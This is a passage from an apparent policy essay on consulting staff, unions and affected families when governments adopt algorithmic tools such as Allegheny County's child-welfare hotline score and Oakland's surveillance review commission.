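Unions can also contribute knowledge without bargaining. The Danish Association of Social Workers helped organise the workshop on job placement, which gave the researchers access to caseworkers from many services. A union that collected members' reports of strange scores could notice a pattern that no single office would see. But a union represents its members, so it has to put their jobs and safety first when these conflict with the public's needs.

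### When staff are wrong or speak only for themselves

Staff can use their experience to correct a bad model, but they can also build their own bad habits into it. The less successful bail judges, for example, might have recommended telephone ownership as an input to their tool, although it predicted misconduct poorly. Testing on past cases offers some protection, because staff have to show that a factor they value is connected with the outcome. It works less well for rare types of case, because there are too few past examples to test the factor reliably.

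Staff and the public can also want different things. One Allegheny supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. This may have been sensible, since overworked investigators can miss serious abuse elsewhere, but the child in that report had no say in the decision. Police officers who object to location tracking may be defending their privacy, while residents want to know whether a patrol came. In Denmark, some caseworkers wanted AI partly to persuade clients to accept an internship, and a client might reasonably want to know how good the evidence was. An agency should therefore ask staff to describe their interests openly and treat them as one consideration among several. If staff have to present every worry as a technical objection, the agency will find it harder to judge which technical objections are sound.

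Consultation can also be symbolic. Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about public technology in three American places. Allegheny County reported six community meetings about its hotline score. The participants named in the documents were mostly agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations, along with a family court judge. None of the documents named the families whose records feed the score as participants. Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies record comments that fit their categories, such as questions about data security, and filter out objections to having the tool at all.

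Their evidence is limited to what agencies wrote down. Minutes may poorly describe what families said at a meeting, and a comment can influence a design without being recorded. But an agency that can't identify any decision affected by a consultation has little reason to expect the public to trust that consultation. Before signing the contract, the agency could publish the main objections, including any to using the tool at all, with its response to each.

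The same documents give agencies a reason not to let staff or charities speak for the people affected. Caseworkers meet many families and can describe patterns that one parent can't see. But they don't know what it is like to avoid a hospital for fear of a search, and a parent under investigation may not tell them. Kuo and colleagues offer a practical way to hear from both groups, with separate paid sessions and anonymous comments passed between them. The agency still has to decide when the groups disagree, as they did about race, but it can no longer claim that staff spoke for everyone.

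Oakland, California, gives residents a stronger position on police surveillance. Before approving a technology, the city council must consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission, which it can reject, and find that the technology's benefits outweigh its costs. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of failing to give it documents it had requested. A similar body for welfare or child protection tools would need paid time, someone to analyse the data, and a rule that the agency can't launch a tool until it has handed over the records.
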